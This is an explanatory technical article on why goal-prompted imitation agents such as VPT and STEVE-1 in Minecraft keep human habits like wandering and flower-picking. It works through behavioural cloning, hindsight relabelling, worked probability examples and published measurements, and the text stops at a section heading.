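# Human habits that persist when an imitation agent is prompted with a goal

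## Imitation agents, prompts and the human habits they learn

An imitation agent is a computer program that learns to act by copying recorded human behaviour. Many of the best-known examples play video games, because people have put a vast amount of gameplay online. These agents receive the screen image and return key presses and mouse movements. Some can also be given a goal through an instruction, such as a line of text or a short video clip.

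Suppose a user tells an imitation agent to collect wood, and the agent stops to pick flowers before continuing to the trees. Human players do this sort of thing constantly, and the agent learned from them, so the detour is not surprising. The instruction may have given the agent the goal of getting wood, which an old habit briefly interrupted. Or it may only have shifted the odds among the many things human players do, making collecting wood more likely than picking flowers without making it a goal. The agent may also have picked the flowers because they were in the way.

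### Learning by copying

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action an agent could take next, given what it has observed so far. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) defines imitation learning as acquiring a policy by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents, known together as "the expert". The learner is generally not meant to outperform the expert. In practice, the "expert" is not always skilled. Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* that an agent trained on a large body of human play will pick up the behaviour of novices and malicious players along with everyone else's.

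The monograph *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) splits the field in two. Behavioural cloning replicates the recorded behaviour directly, while inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the hidden objective behind it. The agents that matter here come from behavioural cloning. Engineers show a neural network what the player saw and adjust the network's weights to raise the probability of what the player then did. For a recording of *T* steps, with observation *o* and action *a* at each step, training minimises the loss

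$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t)$$

where π is the policy and θ stands for the network's weights. A step on which the network gave the player's action a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss. A step on which it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6.

The loss formula scores only the predicted action and has no term for what the player was trying to achieve. A network may still learn a good deal about players' goals, because those goals help to predict their actions. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022), which describes the best-documented Minecraft agent, notes that a cloned model has to infer intent from past frames alone.

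The loss also determines how often the network reproduces minority behaviour. Suppose that in a certain kind of scene, 95 players in 100 keep walking to the tree and five pick a flower, and nothing on the screen so far distinguishes the two groups. If the network gives probability *p* to walking on, its average loss is −0.95 log *p* − 0.05 log(1 − *p*), which is lowest when *p* is 0.95. The best possible imitator therefore picks the flower one time in twenty. A network that never picked it would have a higher loss, so picking it at this rate counts as a success of the training.

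When the agent plays, it typically draws each action at random from these probabilities. In Minecraft it draws twenty actions a second, or 72,000 an hour, so an action with an average probability of one in a thousand will come up about 72 times an hour.

Jelley and colleagues trained an agent on 9,875 hours of human play from *Bleeding Edge*, a team combat game in which players leave their starting island by one of three launch pads. The agent reached a pad in 56% of 1,000 runs and favoured the middle one, as the human players had. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts it as a strength of learning from demonstrations that agents inherit stylistic traits along with effective strategies. A game designer who wants a lifelike opponent would agree, but a user who wants the agent to collect wood may not.

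### What a prompt adds

A prompt is a text, image or video input that names a goal and leaves the agent's weights unchanged. In the notation above, the policy becomes π(*a* | *o*, *g*), where *g* is the goal. The network has to learn how to use *g* before it is prompted, so the recordings it learns from need goals attached. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same cloning loss with an instruction added to the network's input. Other teams use hindsight relabelling, which takes unlabelled play and gives each stretch the outcome it reached as its goal.

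The unprompted policy, also called the behavioural prior, is how an imitation agent behaves when it has no goal. It affects the agent's behaviour even when a prompt is present. In *STEVE-1*, Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023) adapted the Minecraft agent VPT to follow instructions and found that the resulting agent often reverted to its prior behaviour instead of following them. They describe VPT's default behaviour as running around and exploring.

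Leftover behaviour is behaviour that the agent learned from its demonstrators and that persists under a prompt without serving the prompted goal. Identifying it requires some idea of what the agent does when it has no goal, and VPT is still the main source of information on that.

### VPT and its 70,000 hours of Minecraft

Minecraft is a game set in a randomly generated world made of blocks. In survival mode, players start with nothing and have to gather materials, make tools and stay alive, with health and hunger bars on the screen. They gather wood first, hitting a tree for about three seconds to get a log. They turn logs into planks and combine planks into a crafting table, which lets them make wooden tools and then stone ones. The world also has flowers, which players make into dyes, as well as animals, zombies at night, and villages with villagers and chests of goods. Beyond survival,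 players largely choose what to do, so recordings of the game give an imitation agent many different behaviors to learn from.

Baker and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, wanted to clone behaviour from online video, but such video doesn't record which keys the player pressed. So they hired contractors and recorded their play along with every key press and mouse movement. They used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers a player's action from the frames before and after it. It identified 90.6% of key presses correctly in recordings it had not trained on. At first the contractors played survival mode as they normally would. The 1,962 hours include both this general play and recordings of one of the specific tasks they were given later, collecting as much wood as possible.

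Keyword searches then turned up about 270,000 hours of video, which the team cut to about 70,000. The inverse dynamics model filled in the missing actions, and a network with half a billion weights learned to imitate the labelled play. VPT's habits therefore come from the people in the videos. The contractors' habits affect it only indirectly, because their play trained the inverse dynamics model, and the two groups may well play differently. After the seventh of its 30 passes through the training data, VPT started getting worse at predicting the contractors' actions while it continued to improve on the web videos. Baker and colleagues suggest two possible explanations, a difference in play and a difference in how the footage looks.

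The filtering of the original 270,000 hours of video determined which human habits stayed in the data. The team rejected videos whose titles or descriptions contained words such as "multiplayer" or "timelapse". A classifier trained on 8,800 hand-labelled screenshots then removed footage from other game modes and footage showing logos or the player's face. These filters tested the kind of game and the look of the picture, but not whether the player was getting anything done, so a clean recording of an hour's aimless strolling would pass.

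Dropping "multiplayer" videos probably reduced the amount of griefing in the footage. Griefing is deliberately harming other players, their property or a game's inhabitants for its own sake. A person alone in a world has no other players to harm, but can still harm villagers. The team dropped the videos to match their single-player test environment, not to reduce griefing.

The team deliberately removed one habit, idleness. Human players press no keys and don't move the mouse on 35% of steps, perhaps while they wait for something in the game or fetch a glass of water. By the arithmetic above, a good imitator should also idle on 35% of steps. Early versions of the clone often idled on more than 95%, so the team deleted idle frames from the training data. An imitation agent can therefore exaggerate a habit as well as reproduce it, and how often humans do something is only a rough guide to how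 often their imitator will.

Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in a newer agent, *NitroGen*, which cloned play from more than 1,000 games. Training on the raw 71,000 hours of recordings produced a model that predicted inaction too often, so they kept only stretches in which the player was pressing something on at least half of the steps. This left about 40,000 hours.

### An hour with no goal

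Baker and colleagues ran VPT in fresh survival worlds for 2,500 episodes of 60 minutes each and gave it no goal. It chopped trees and made planks, gathered flowers and crafted dyes from them, killed zombies, hunted animals, and ate berries and mushrooms. It also found villages and took rare items from their chests. It could swim, and climb by repeatedly jumping and placing a block under itself.

Without a prompt, VPT crafted an average of 0.19 crafting tables an hour, while the contractors crafted 5.44. This gap of nearly thirty to one doesn't show how much time VPT lost to picking flowers, because crafting also requires opening a menu and dragging items to the right slots with a mouse, and a clumsy agent would make few tables however single-minded it was. The list of other activities doesn't show how the hour was divided between them either. The episodes do show that flower-picking, hunting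 and chest-looting are part of VPT's unprompted policy. These acts aren't off-task when no goal is set, and they become candidates for leftover behaviour only once a prompt names something else.

VPT and STEVE-1 are old agents, and weak by present standards. On OpenHA, a set of Minecraft tasks with instructions, Liu and colleagues list success rates of 3.5% for VPT and 5.0% for STEVE-1. Their own agent reached 69.6%, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, a general commercial model with no special game training listed, reached 82.7%. These rates count only finished tasks, so they don't show whether an agent also kept human habits, such as picking flowers along the way. Liu and colleagues trained their agent on demonstrations by scripted programs instead of human play, partly to avoid what they call the "idle traversal" of raw human gameplay, so its result doesn't show that better imitators lose human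 habits. Game-TARS, the strongest agent in their comparison that did learn from human play, reached 64.5%, but its training also included reinforcement learning (training by reward).

### Four explanations for the flowers

The agent in the opening example may have picked flowers out of inherited habit, because players crossing a meadow tend to pick them whatever their goal. Baker and colleagues describe what looks like habit in an experimental version of VPT that accepted text. When they gave it the materials for a stone pickaxe and asked for a wooden one, a weaker tool, it often made the stone one instead. They attribute this to the prior probability of what human players would craft next with those materials.

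Some acts that look like habit are useful detours. The same text-conditioned agent covered extra ground when told to collect seeds. Baker and colleagues think it probably had to walk to find grass, which yields seeds but does not grow in every region of a Minecraft world. Someone scoring the episode for wandering might still have marked it down. Crossing a meadow could similarly help an agent get wood, though it is hard to see how a flower would.

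A third possible explanation is lack of skill. An agent that swings at a tree trunk and misses will hit whatever is next to it, including flowers. When told to collect wood or seeds, the text-conditioned agent collected slightly more dirt than expected, probably because it is easy to hit the ground by mistake when aiming at grass or a tree. A count of the items collected would include the dirt but wouldn't show whether the agent was aiming for it.

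The agent may also have misread the goal, and responded to "collect wood" as if it meant collecting plants in general. Lifshitz and colleagues report that such errors were among STEVE-1's most common. When shown a video of someone punching a cow, for example, the agent might run to the nearest animal of any kind and punch it. They found that these errors became rarer with more training. When asked to look up and punch a tree, a version trained on less data often looked up and punched the air.

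Experiments can help distinguish these explanations because each predicts something different. A habit should appear at a similar rate when the prompt is missing or names an unrelated goal. A detour should disappear when the thing the agent needs is already in front of it. Misses should cluster around the target, and a misreading should become less common when the prompt is clearer. The causes can occur together, and a single recording is seldom enough to tell them apart.

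A single recording can badly mislead viewers about why an agent acted as it did. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) studied a version of VPT further trained to obtain a diamond pickaxe, a task that starts with chopping trees. When they made a villager in brown clothes stand still under green leaves, the agent often punched the villager to death. On video this looks like griefing, which an agent trained on human play could have learned. Jucys and colleagues concluded that the agent had mistaken the villager for a tree trunk.

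## How training ties human habits to goals

Recorded Minecraft play isn't labelled with the goals that a prompted agent has to learn from, because players rarely say what they are about to do. Paying people to watch the footage and write down a goal for every few seconds would be slow and expensive, so Lifshitz and colleagues trained STEVE-1 using hindsight relabelling, which treats the outcome of each stretch of play as its goal. This needs no human labeller, but it ties each goal to everything the player did on the way there.

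### Labelling play with its own outcome

The team call their version packed hindsight relabelling because it packs several goals into one recording. The procedure starts at the beginning of a 640-step segment, or 32 seconds of play. It moves forward a random number of steps between 15 and 200, marks the moment it lands on, and repeats this until it reaches the end of the segment. The marks are about 108 steps apart on average, so a segment holds about six.

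Each marked moment becomes the goal for all the steps since the previous mark. The goal is a video embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the 16 frames (about 0.8 seconds of play) leading up to the mark. MineCLIP, a network trained to match Minecraft videos with their transcripts, computes the embedding. A second, smaller network translates text into the same kind of embedding, so users can type their goals.

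Each step in the data now has three parts: the frames so far, the player's action, and an embedding of a moment the player reached within the next ten seconds. Training minimises the usual cloning loss, with the embedding as an extra input to the network.

Suppose a player crosses a meadow, picks a flower on the way and breaks a log off a tree eight seconds after setting out. If one mark lands at the start of the walk and the next on the log, all 160 steps between them get the log as their goal, including the steps spent on the flower. The loss is higher when the network gives picking the flower a low probability under that goal, so training adjusts the weights to make it more likely. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) describes methods of this kind as treating each action as optimal for the outcome that followed it.

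The embedding doesn't include the flower because it covers only the last 16 frames, when the player was at the tree. A mark just after the flower would make the flower the goal, which would be a fairer label for those steps, but with these settings a mark falls within 16 steps of any given moment only about 15% of the time. Otherwise the flower is labelled with something the player did later. Training went through the data nearly three times and drew new marks whenever it sampled a segment, so the same flower may have counted as a step towards a log on one pass and towards a sheep on another.

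STEVE-1 learned to treat the end of a stretch literally as the goal. When Lifshitz and colleagues prompted it with a clip of someone hitting a block without breaking it, the agent avoided breaking blocks. A person would probably have taken the clip as a request to break the block, but in the training data, when a stretch ended in mid-swing, the block was still there.

The team chose the marks at random for simplicity and to cover a wide range of goals. They also tested maximum stretch lengths of 100, 200, 300 and 400 steps. The agent did best with a maximum of about 200, and its performance fell as the stretches got longer. The team attributed this decline to noise, because the actions in a long stretch are less related to how it ends. This explanation fits the flower example, but the test measured what the agent collected and how far it travelled, not how many detours it made. Longer stretches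 also give the network less practice at reaching nearby goals, which the test tasks required, and this could explain some of the decline.

A later method, from *Open-World Skill Discovery from Unsegmented Demonstrations* (2025), uses an unprompted network to predict the player's actions and cuts the recording where the prediction error jumps, on the assumption that the player has started doing something else. In Minecraft, agents trained on these segments improved their average performance on short tasks by 63.7% in one comparison and 52.1% in another. These figures don't show whether the agents also made fewer detours. The method should separate an unexpected detour to a flower from the walk around it, but a detour that almost every player makes would be easy to predict and would probably stay in the segment.

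### Habits that come from another agent

STEVE-1's training data contained 54 million frames, 39 million of them from OpenAI's contractors. In these recordings, they had 10 to 20 minutes to build a house or obtain a diamond pickaxe, so they had more reason to hurry than people playing for fun. The other 15 million frames, or 28%, came from versions of VPT playing by themselves.

Lifshitz and colleagues generated these frames by picking two of five VPT versions for each episode and switching between them at random, about once every 50 seconds. They also occasionally turned the agent by a random angle. They wanted examples of an agent changing tasks partway through because they expected these to make STEVE-1 easier to steer.

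Relabelling treats this footage exactly like human play. If a VPT agent was running around and came across a tree by chance, training treated the running around as part of the correct way to reach a tree. STEVE-1 could therefore pick up VPT's habits both from these frames and from its starting weights, which the team copied from a trained VPT model. The additional training used only about 1% as much computing power as VPT's own, and the team believes most of STEVE-1's abilities came from VPT. They also warn that biases from the original training can remain after an agent has learned to follow instructions.

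Eysenbach and colleagues prove that repeatedly relabelling an agent's own play and retraining on it can make the agent worse at reaching its goals. STEVE-1 went through only one round, using play from VPT agents that had no prompts, so the proof doesn't show that the VPT frames did any harm. Lifshitz and colleagues included these frames because they expected them to help.

### How far a prompt shifts the odds

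With unlimited data and a perfect network, relabelled training would teach the agent how often players took each action in stretches that ended in a particular goal. A short derivation shows what this means for habits. Let *o* be what the agent has seen, *a* an action and *g* a goal. The probability that a player takes action *a* and goes on to reach *g* can be written in two ways:

$$p(a \mid o)\, p(g \mid o, a) = p(g \mid o)\, p(a \mid o, g)$$

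Dividing both sides by *p*(*g* | *o*), which is the same for every action, gives

$$p(a \mid o, g) \propto p(a \mid o)\, p(g \mid o, a)$$

The left side is the prompted policy. The right side is the unprompted policy times the chance that players who took this action went on to reach the goal. Eysenbach and colleagues derive the same formula for agents trained on relabelled play.

The table illustrates this with 1,000 players in a meadow who can see a tree. The numbers are invented, and each act counts as a single choice.

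| Act | Unprompted probability | Chance of getting wood afterwards | Players who got wood | Probability when prompted for wood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chop the tree | 0.20 | 0.6 | 120 | 0.43 |
| Wander | 0.50 | 0.2 | 100 | 0.36 |
| Pick flowers | 0.20 | 0.2 | 40 | 0.14 |
| Hit an animal | 0.10 | 0.2 | 20 | 0.07 |

Of the 280 players who got wood, 120 began by chopping, so the prompted agent chops with probability 120/280, or 0.43, and still does something else more than half the time. Wandering, flower-picking and hitting animals occur in the same 5:2:1 ratio as without a prompt, because players were equally likely to get wood after each.

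An agent that always chopped would get wood 60% of the time. If the prompted agent makes one choice and then carries on as the players would have, it gets wood 37% of the time, compared with 28% for the unprompted policy. The prompt helps, but the agent is copying players who got wood, and many of them got it slowly.

The last column depends only on the ratios between the chances, so it would be the same if chopping led to wood 6% of the time and everything else 2% of the time. An act disappears under a prompt only if no player who did it went on to reach the goal. Picking a flower takes little time and hardly affects whether a player reaches a nearby tree in the next ten seconds. Short, harmless detours should therefore be the hardest for a prompt to remove.

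A goal prompt makes an imitation agent only slightly more likely to choose an act that players rarely choose, even if the act works well. Suppose one player in 100 uses a trick that always produces wood, and everyone else succeeds 20% of the time. An agent prompted for wood would use the trick only 4.8% of the time.

In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) proves an exact version of this result for agents that imitate only successful attempts. He defines action-influence as the variance in the chance of success across the actions the original policy might choose, divided by the square of the average chance. In every situation, action-influence equals both the relative increase in the chance of success from choosing one action with the new policy and the chi-squared divergence, which measures how much the policy changes. In the wood example, all three are 0.33, which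 matches the rise from 28% to 37%.

In a more extreme example from Russo, an agent chooses equally often between two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Imitating only its successes makes it choose the better option 50.5% of the time, which gains just 1% of what it would gain by always choosing that option. Russo sees such small changes as a form of safety, since exact imitation of successes never lowers the success rate and fails only by leaving the policy almost unchanged. The same theorem implies a drawback for someone who wants to remove a habit, because imitating successes may barely reduce a habit that makes little difference to success.

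If the players are instead on an open plain with no tree nearby, and have a 1% chance of getting wood in the next ten seconds whatever they do, the formula multiplies the probability of every act by the same number. The agent therefore wanders half the time, just as it would without a prompt. Wandering is useful here because the agent has to find a tree. STEVE-1 itself might behave differently, because its data would contain very few stretches that began far from any tree and ended with a log. Lifshitz and colleagues point out that tasks longer than 200 steps fall outside what it learned from.

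The formula also pools players with different intentions. Someone who was chasing a sheep and broke a log on the way counts as a wood collector for those steps. If players had labelled their own goals, the data for wood would contain only the detours of people who were trying to get wood. Eysenbach and colleagues describe relabelled training as averaging together the behaviour from all tasks, then giving more weight to the actions that led to the goal. The averaging can do more harm than the weighting repairs. In their small worked example with two tasks, the resulting agent scores about 13% worse than the policies that produced its data. They expect averaging to hurt when different tasks call for different actions in the same places. This is true of a Minecraft meadow, where a player might be there for the trees, the flowers or the sheep.

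### Working out which player to copy

The example so far has used a single scene, but agents such as VPT also use earlier frames. Russo notes that this is necessary when the data come from a mixture of policies, as recordings of many people do. Someone who has been strolling for the last minute is more likely to stroll next than someone who has been chopping, even if both are now looking at the same tree.

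When VPT plays, it doesn't receive a list of its past key presses, but the earlier frames show a good deal about where it went and what it hit. Its recent actions therefore influence which kind of player it imitates next. Learning to predict people accurately from their past behaviour is enough to produce this effect, without an explicit category for each kind of player.

Suppose 20% of the players are sightseers, who wander on 90% of steps, and 80% are workers, who wander on 30%. At the start the agent wanders with probability 0.42, the average over both groups. Each wandering step is three times as likely from a sightseer as from a worker, so it triples the odds that the player is a sightseer:

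| Wandering steps so far | Weight on sightseer | Chance of wandering next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

Three random steps in the wrong direction have made the agent act mostly like a sightseer. This is correct imitation, because most people who wander for three steps in a row are sightseers. Over many episodes, an exact imitator would also wander on 42% of steps, as the players did, but about a fifth of episodes would be almost entirely sightseeing and the rest would contain much less of it.

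Testing such an agent on only a few runs can miss sightseeing episodes. Lifshitz and colleagues ran ten episodes for each prompt. If one episode in five were a sightseeing episode, ten runs would include none about 11% of the time, and the test would overstate how consistently the agent pursues its goal.

A prompt can make the agent more likely to copy a worker again. Suppose that, after three wandering steps, a worker would get wood in half of all stretches and a sightseer in a tenth. Prompting for wood then divides the odds of copying a sightseer by five, and the sightseer's weight falls from 0.87 to 0.57. This offsets about one and a half wandering steps. If the agent keeps wandering, each new step adds evidence for the sightseer, while the prompt stays the same.

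STEVE-1 may not get this balance exactly right. In training, each goal was replaced after at most 200 steps, but in the team's tests one prompt stayed for 3,000. The network therefore had little chance to learn how much weight to give an old, unchanged goal relative to a long record of its own wandering.

### Habits that outgrow the players' own

In the sightseer example, an agent that wanders more than the players did must have an imperfect model of them. Early versions of VPT exaggerated a habit in this way, often idling for more than 95% of steps when the players had idled for 35%.

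A small error can have an effect this large. Suppose an idle player stays idle on the next step with probability 0.98, and an active player goes idle with probability 0.0108. Over a long recording, this player is idle about 35% of the time. If the network learns 0.9995 instead of 0.98 and gets everything else right, it will be idle about 96% of the time. The mistake adds only about 0.05 to the average loss on idle steps, so it would be easy to miss during training. Baker and colleagues don't say what caused the rise in VPT, and this is only one possible explanation.

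The team found one way that a flawed model can produce idleness that isn't in its training data. An early version of the agent predicted each key separately. Suppose half of the players press "forward" and "attack" together, and the other half press "left" and "drop". Each of the four keys then has a probability of 50%, so an agent that decides on each key independently will press none of them on one step in 16, even though every player pressed two. The early agent often stood idle even after the team had deleted every idle frame from its training data. The team replaced this design with one that predicts most combinations of keys together.

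Deleting idle frames helped the agent craft more, but in later tests the team got slightly better results by deleting only runs of three or more idle frames than by deleting all of them. Some idleness is probably part of playing well, such as a brief wait between clicks.

Even a perfect model of the players can go wrong if they knew something that the agent can't see. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues explain why in *Shaking the foundations* (2021), using a game in which one box contains a prize and another a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. An imitator that has watched the expert many times, but doesn't know where the prize is, has to pick a box at random. Because the expert's box held the prize in every recording, the imitator becomes certain that it has picked the right box, when its actual chance is one half.

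The error comes from counting its own choice as evidence. If θ is the hidden fact, *a* the action and *o* the result, the imitator's belief after acting is

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\, P(a \mid \theta)\, P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The middle factor is the probability that an expert who knew θ would have chosen this action. It belongs in the formula when an expert chose the action, but not when the imitator chose it without knowing θ.

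With the factor left in, an agent can grow more confident as it fails. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. When the imitator plays a machine, its own choice multiplies the odds that this machine is the best, compared with any one of the others, by six. A loss then divides those odds by three, so they are still twice what they were before the imitator played.

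In two of three sample runs, the imitator settled on the wrong machine. In one of these, it played the same machine 19 times out of 20 and was paid five times. When the researchers left out the middle factor, the agent ended up playing mostly the best machine in all three runs. More data or a larger network doesn't remove the bias, because the recordings don't show what the expert knew.

Something similar could keep a Minecraft agent wandering. A player who remembers a forest behind a hill will walk straight across an empty plain to reach it. If an imitation agent drifts onto the same plain, its recent frames look like the start of that walk, so it may keep going even though there is no forest ahead. On video, this would be hard to distinguish from a habit of strolling.

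The problem also occurs outside games. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, call it latching, meaning that an agent repeats what it has just done. They cite earlier reports of driving imitators that got stuck repeating their steering, braking or acceleration. In their own version of the slot machine problem, some agents were still repeating their first random choice after 2,000 steps. Small changes to the settings determined whether an agent latched or recovered. Agents recovered in a wider range of settings when the expert made more mistakes, which makes sense, because an unreliable expert's choices are weaker evidence.

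How much this matters for VPT or STEVE-1 depends on how much the screen reveals about the player's intentions. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible when observations make the task and the expert's intentions clear. The agent can usually infer what a player intends when the player is standing in front of a tree, but it may not be able to when the player is on an empty plain.

They also point out that a goal can mislead an agent, just as its own actions can. In the recordings, a stretch that ends with the player getting a log is strong evidence that a tree was nearby. But a user can ask for wood when the agent is in the middle of a desert, and the agent may then act like a player who knows that a tree is ten seconds away.

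## Measurements of wandering and collecting in prompted Minecraft agents

If a prompt only shifts an agent's odds, the prompted act should become much more common, while short, harmless detours stay nearly as common as before. Checking this requires counts of what an agent does with and without a prompt. Baker and colleagues (2022) published such counts for a version of VPT, a Minecraft agent, that accepts text, and Lifshitz and colleagues (2023) did so for STEVE-1, also in Minecraft. Both teams were testing how well they could steer their agents, so they mostly counted things they had asked for. The evidence about habits that persist despite the prompt comes from what the agents collected when the prompt named something else.

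### Prompts made from players' commentary

Baker and colleagues labeled play with what players said during it, rather than with its outcome, because people who record themselves sometimes announce their plans. About 17,000 hours of their footage had closed captions. They cut this footage into 30-second chunks and gave every frame in a chunk the same text, made up of all the captions in the chunk plus the line before and the line after. They converted each text into a list of 4,096 numbers and added it to the input of a smaller VPT model, with about 220 million weights. They then trained the model on the captioned footage for four passes.

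Thirty seconds is 600 steps, three times the longest stretch in STEVE-1's training data. If a player says "let's get some wood" and then spends five seconds on a flower, those five seconds get a caption about wood, much as they would under hindsight relabelling. Unlike relabelled goals, captions can also be unrelated to anything in the footage, because players often talk about something other than what they are doing, such as yesterday's episode while chopping a tree. The more often this happens, the less the words help predict the actions, and the less a network will learn to change its behaviour when the words change.

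The team wrote seven prompts in the style of a player's commentary. One was "I'm going to explore", and the others were about finding water, chopping wood, collecting seeds, collecting dirt, digging as far as possible and making a house. The agent played 1,000 five-minute episodes with each prompt. The team recorded the farthest distance it reached from its starting point and how many wheat seeds, oak logs and blocks of dirt it collected.

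All four measures moved in the expected direction. The agent travelled significantly farther when told to explore or find water. It collected the most seeds under the seed prompt and the most oak logs under the wood prompt, and it gathered a lot of dirt when told to collect dirt or dig. With 1,000 episodes per prompt, these results are unlikely to be due to chance. Baker and colleagues still judged the steering too weak to be useful in practice.

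The experiment had no unprompted agent, so the team could compare each prompt only with the other six, which is a poor way to find habits. If the agent spent a fifth of every episode chopping trees regardless of the prompt, the wood counts would be higher for all seven prompts, and nothing in the comparison would look unusual.

A drop in an activity can also be misleading. The agent collected less wood when told to find water, and the team guesses this is because no trees grow in water. The prompt may have just sent the agent somewhere without trees, rather than weakening its habit of chopping them.

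### Flowers, houses and pickaxes

Baker and colleagues couldn't get the agent to gather flowers or hunt animals on request, although VPT does both without a prompt. They point out that players do these things less often early in the game than they gather dirt, wood or seeds, and that hunting is much harder.

The way people talk may also have contributed. By the formula in the previous section, a prompt multiplies the unprompted probability of each act by the chance that the prompt's words accompany that act in the recordings. Players might announce a trip to the forest, but few would announce every flower they pick on the way. If players mention flowers no more often while picking them than at other times, a prompt about flowers multiplies the probability of every act by the same number, which leaves the agent's behavior unchanged. Habits that people don't comment on would then be hard to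 prompt, even if the agent performs them regularly.

The house prompt also failed. The team watched videos of the agent and weren't convinced that it took more steps towards building a house than it did under other prompts. This is weak evidence about habits because building a house is difficult. The contractors had ten minutes to build even a basic house, while the agent's episodes lasted five minutes.

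The crafting test is more informative. The team put the agent in front of an open crafting window with various materials and told it which item to make. The prompts had no significant effect on what it made, and it often made a stone pickaxe when the prompt named a wooden one. A useful detour or poor aim cannot explain this result, because the agent had nothing to search for and no tree to miss. It could clearly operate the crafting window, since it produced a pickaxe.

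Baker and colleagues attribute this to what players usually craft next, which the game's rules make unusually predictable. A player needs a wooden pickaxe to mine the cobblestone for a stone one, so anyone holding cobblestone has almost certainly made a wooden pickaxe already and has little reason to make another.

An invented example shows how far a prompt would have to shift the odds to overcome this. Suppose that players with these materials make the stone pickaxe 50 times as often as the wooden one, and that they are ten times as likely to be talking about a wooden pickaxe when making one as when making a stone one. The prompt then cuts the odds in favour of stone from 50 to 1 down to 5 to 1, but the agent still makes the stone pickaxe five times out of six.

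An agent that had never learned what "wooden" means would also make the stone pickaxe. The item it makes therefore doesn't show whether the cause is a strong habit or a misunderstood prompt, especially as the team say only that this happens "often" and give no rate. A better test would compare the probability that the network gives to the wooden pickaxe under different prompts. If the agent understood the word, this probability would rise with the right prompt, even if the agent still nearly always made the stone pickaxe.

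### STEVE-1 compared with unprompted VPT

Lifshitz and colleagues added the comparison that the VPT experiment lacked. They tested STEVE-1 on 11 simple goals that it could reach within two and a half minutes, such as chopping a tree, breaking a flower, going swimming or looking at the sky. It played ten episodes with each prompt, using the same ten starting worlds for every prompt. An unprompted VPT agent played 110 episodes. Lifshitz and colleagues recorded the farthest each agent got from the start and the most logs, seeds and dirt blocks it held at once.

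The first two columns of the table give the reported results for STEVE-1 with the relevant text prompt. The last column is the first divided by the second, and roughly indicates how much effect prompting the text-conditioned VPT had.

| Measure | STEVE-1 relative to unprompted VPT | STEVE-1 relative to text-conditioned VPT | Text-conditioned VPT relative to unprompted VPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt | 75 times | 3.3 times | 23 times |
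| Seeds | 22 times | 8.1 times | 2.7 times |
| Wood | 4.9 times | 4.4 times | 1.1 times |
| Distance | 4.3 times | 2.2 times | 2.0 times |

These ratios depend on how rare something is in unprompted play as well as on how well the prompt works. The ratio for dirt is much larger than the one for wood because unprompted VPT hardly ever collects dirt but often chops trees without a prompt. The text-conditioned VPT collected only slightly more wood than the unprompted agent, even though its episodes were twice as long.

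That last comparison probably understates the effect of the text prompt. The unprompted agent was an "early-game" version of VPT, which Baker and colleagues had trained further on videos of players starting out in new worlds. In their tests, this training alone made the agent collect 4.3 times as many logs. The text-conditioned agent was built from a version without this training.

The same choice of comparison affects the STEVE-1 figures. STEVE-1 and the early-game VPT were trained differently, so the ratios mix the effect of the prompt with the effect of that training. It would have been fairer to compare STEVE-1 with and without a goal. This was possible because the team left out the goal a tenth of the time during training so that the network would also learn to act without one.

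STEVE-1 also used guidance, a way of choosing actions that exaggerates the difference between the prompted and unprompted outputs. In another of the team's tests, guidance alone multiplied the wood STEVE-1 collected by 15, so without guidance its lead over unprompted VPT would probably disappear.

To see how steering develops as the agent trains on more data, the team also gave partly trained versions of STEVE-1 a video prompt for one task and measured the results on that task and on others. Irrelevant prompts are a useful control because an agent that was only getting better at Minecraft would collect more wood under every prompt, whereas one that was getting better at following prompts would do so mainly when the prompt showed someone breaking wood.

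When STEVE-1 was prompted to collect wood or dirt, the amount it collected stayed roughly level until it had trained on 60 million frames, then rose quickly. Seed collection and distance travelled, under their own prompts, hardly improved after 20 million. A test at 50 million frames would therefore have made the wood and dirt prompts look much less effective than they later became. STEVE-1 trained on 160 million frames in total, and the team expected more data to help further.

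### Activities that nobody counted

Neither team counted the flowers their prompted agents picked, the animals they hit or the chests they opened. They also didn't measure how long the agents stood still or what share of an episode they spent on the task. Their measurements could detect a habit only if it left the agent with logs, seeds or dirt, or took it far from where it started.

An agent can score well on collecting and still spend much of an episode on other activity. STEVE-1's inventory peaked at an average of 26.7 blocks of dirt with its best dirt prompt. Breaking a block of dirt by hand takes a little under a second, so this is about 20 seconds of digging in a 150-second episode. Some of the remaining time must have gone on finding soil, aiming and picking up the blocks, but the agent could also have wandered for a minute without changing its score.

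For tasks that don't produce an item, the team used MineCLIP, the network that turns clips into embeddings. They measured how close the agent came to the goal's embedding throughout the episode and kept only the closest match. This is a reasonable way to check whether the agent did the task at all, but it doesn't measure persistence, because an agent that looked at the sky for a second and wandered for the rest of the episode could get a perfect score.

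To check these scores, the team watched the videos and noted how often the agent achieved each of the 11 goals under each prompt, including goals the prompt had not named. This is the closest either paper comes to recording leftover behaviour. For most prompts, the agent achieved the prompted goal more often than any other. However, it broke wood more often than leaves when prompted to break leaves, explored more often than it swam when prompted to swim, and swam more often than it went underwater when prompted to go underwater.

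Exploring instead of swimming looks like VPT's old habit of running around, but it could also be a useful detour, because an agent that starts on dry land has to find water first. Collecting wood is also ambiguous, because leaves and logs are parts of the same tree and an agent reaching for one can easily hit the other. The reviewers recorded how often the agent achieved each goal but not how long it spent, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right in either case.

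### Dirt that the prompt didn't ask for

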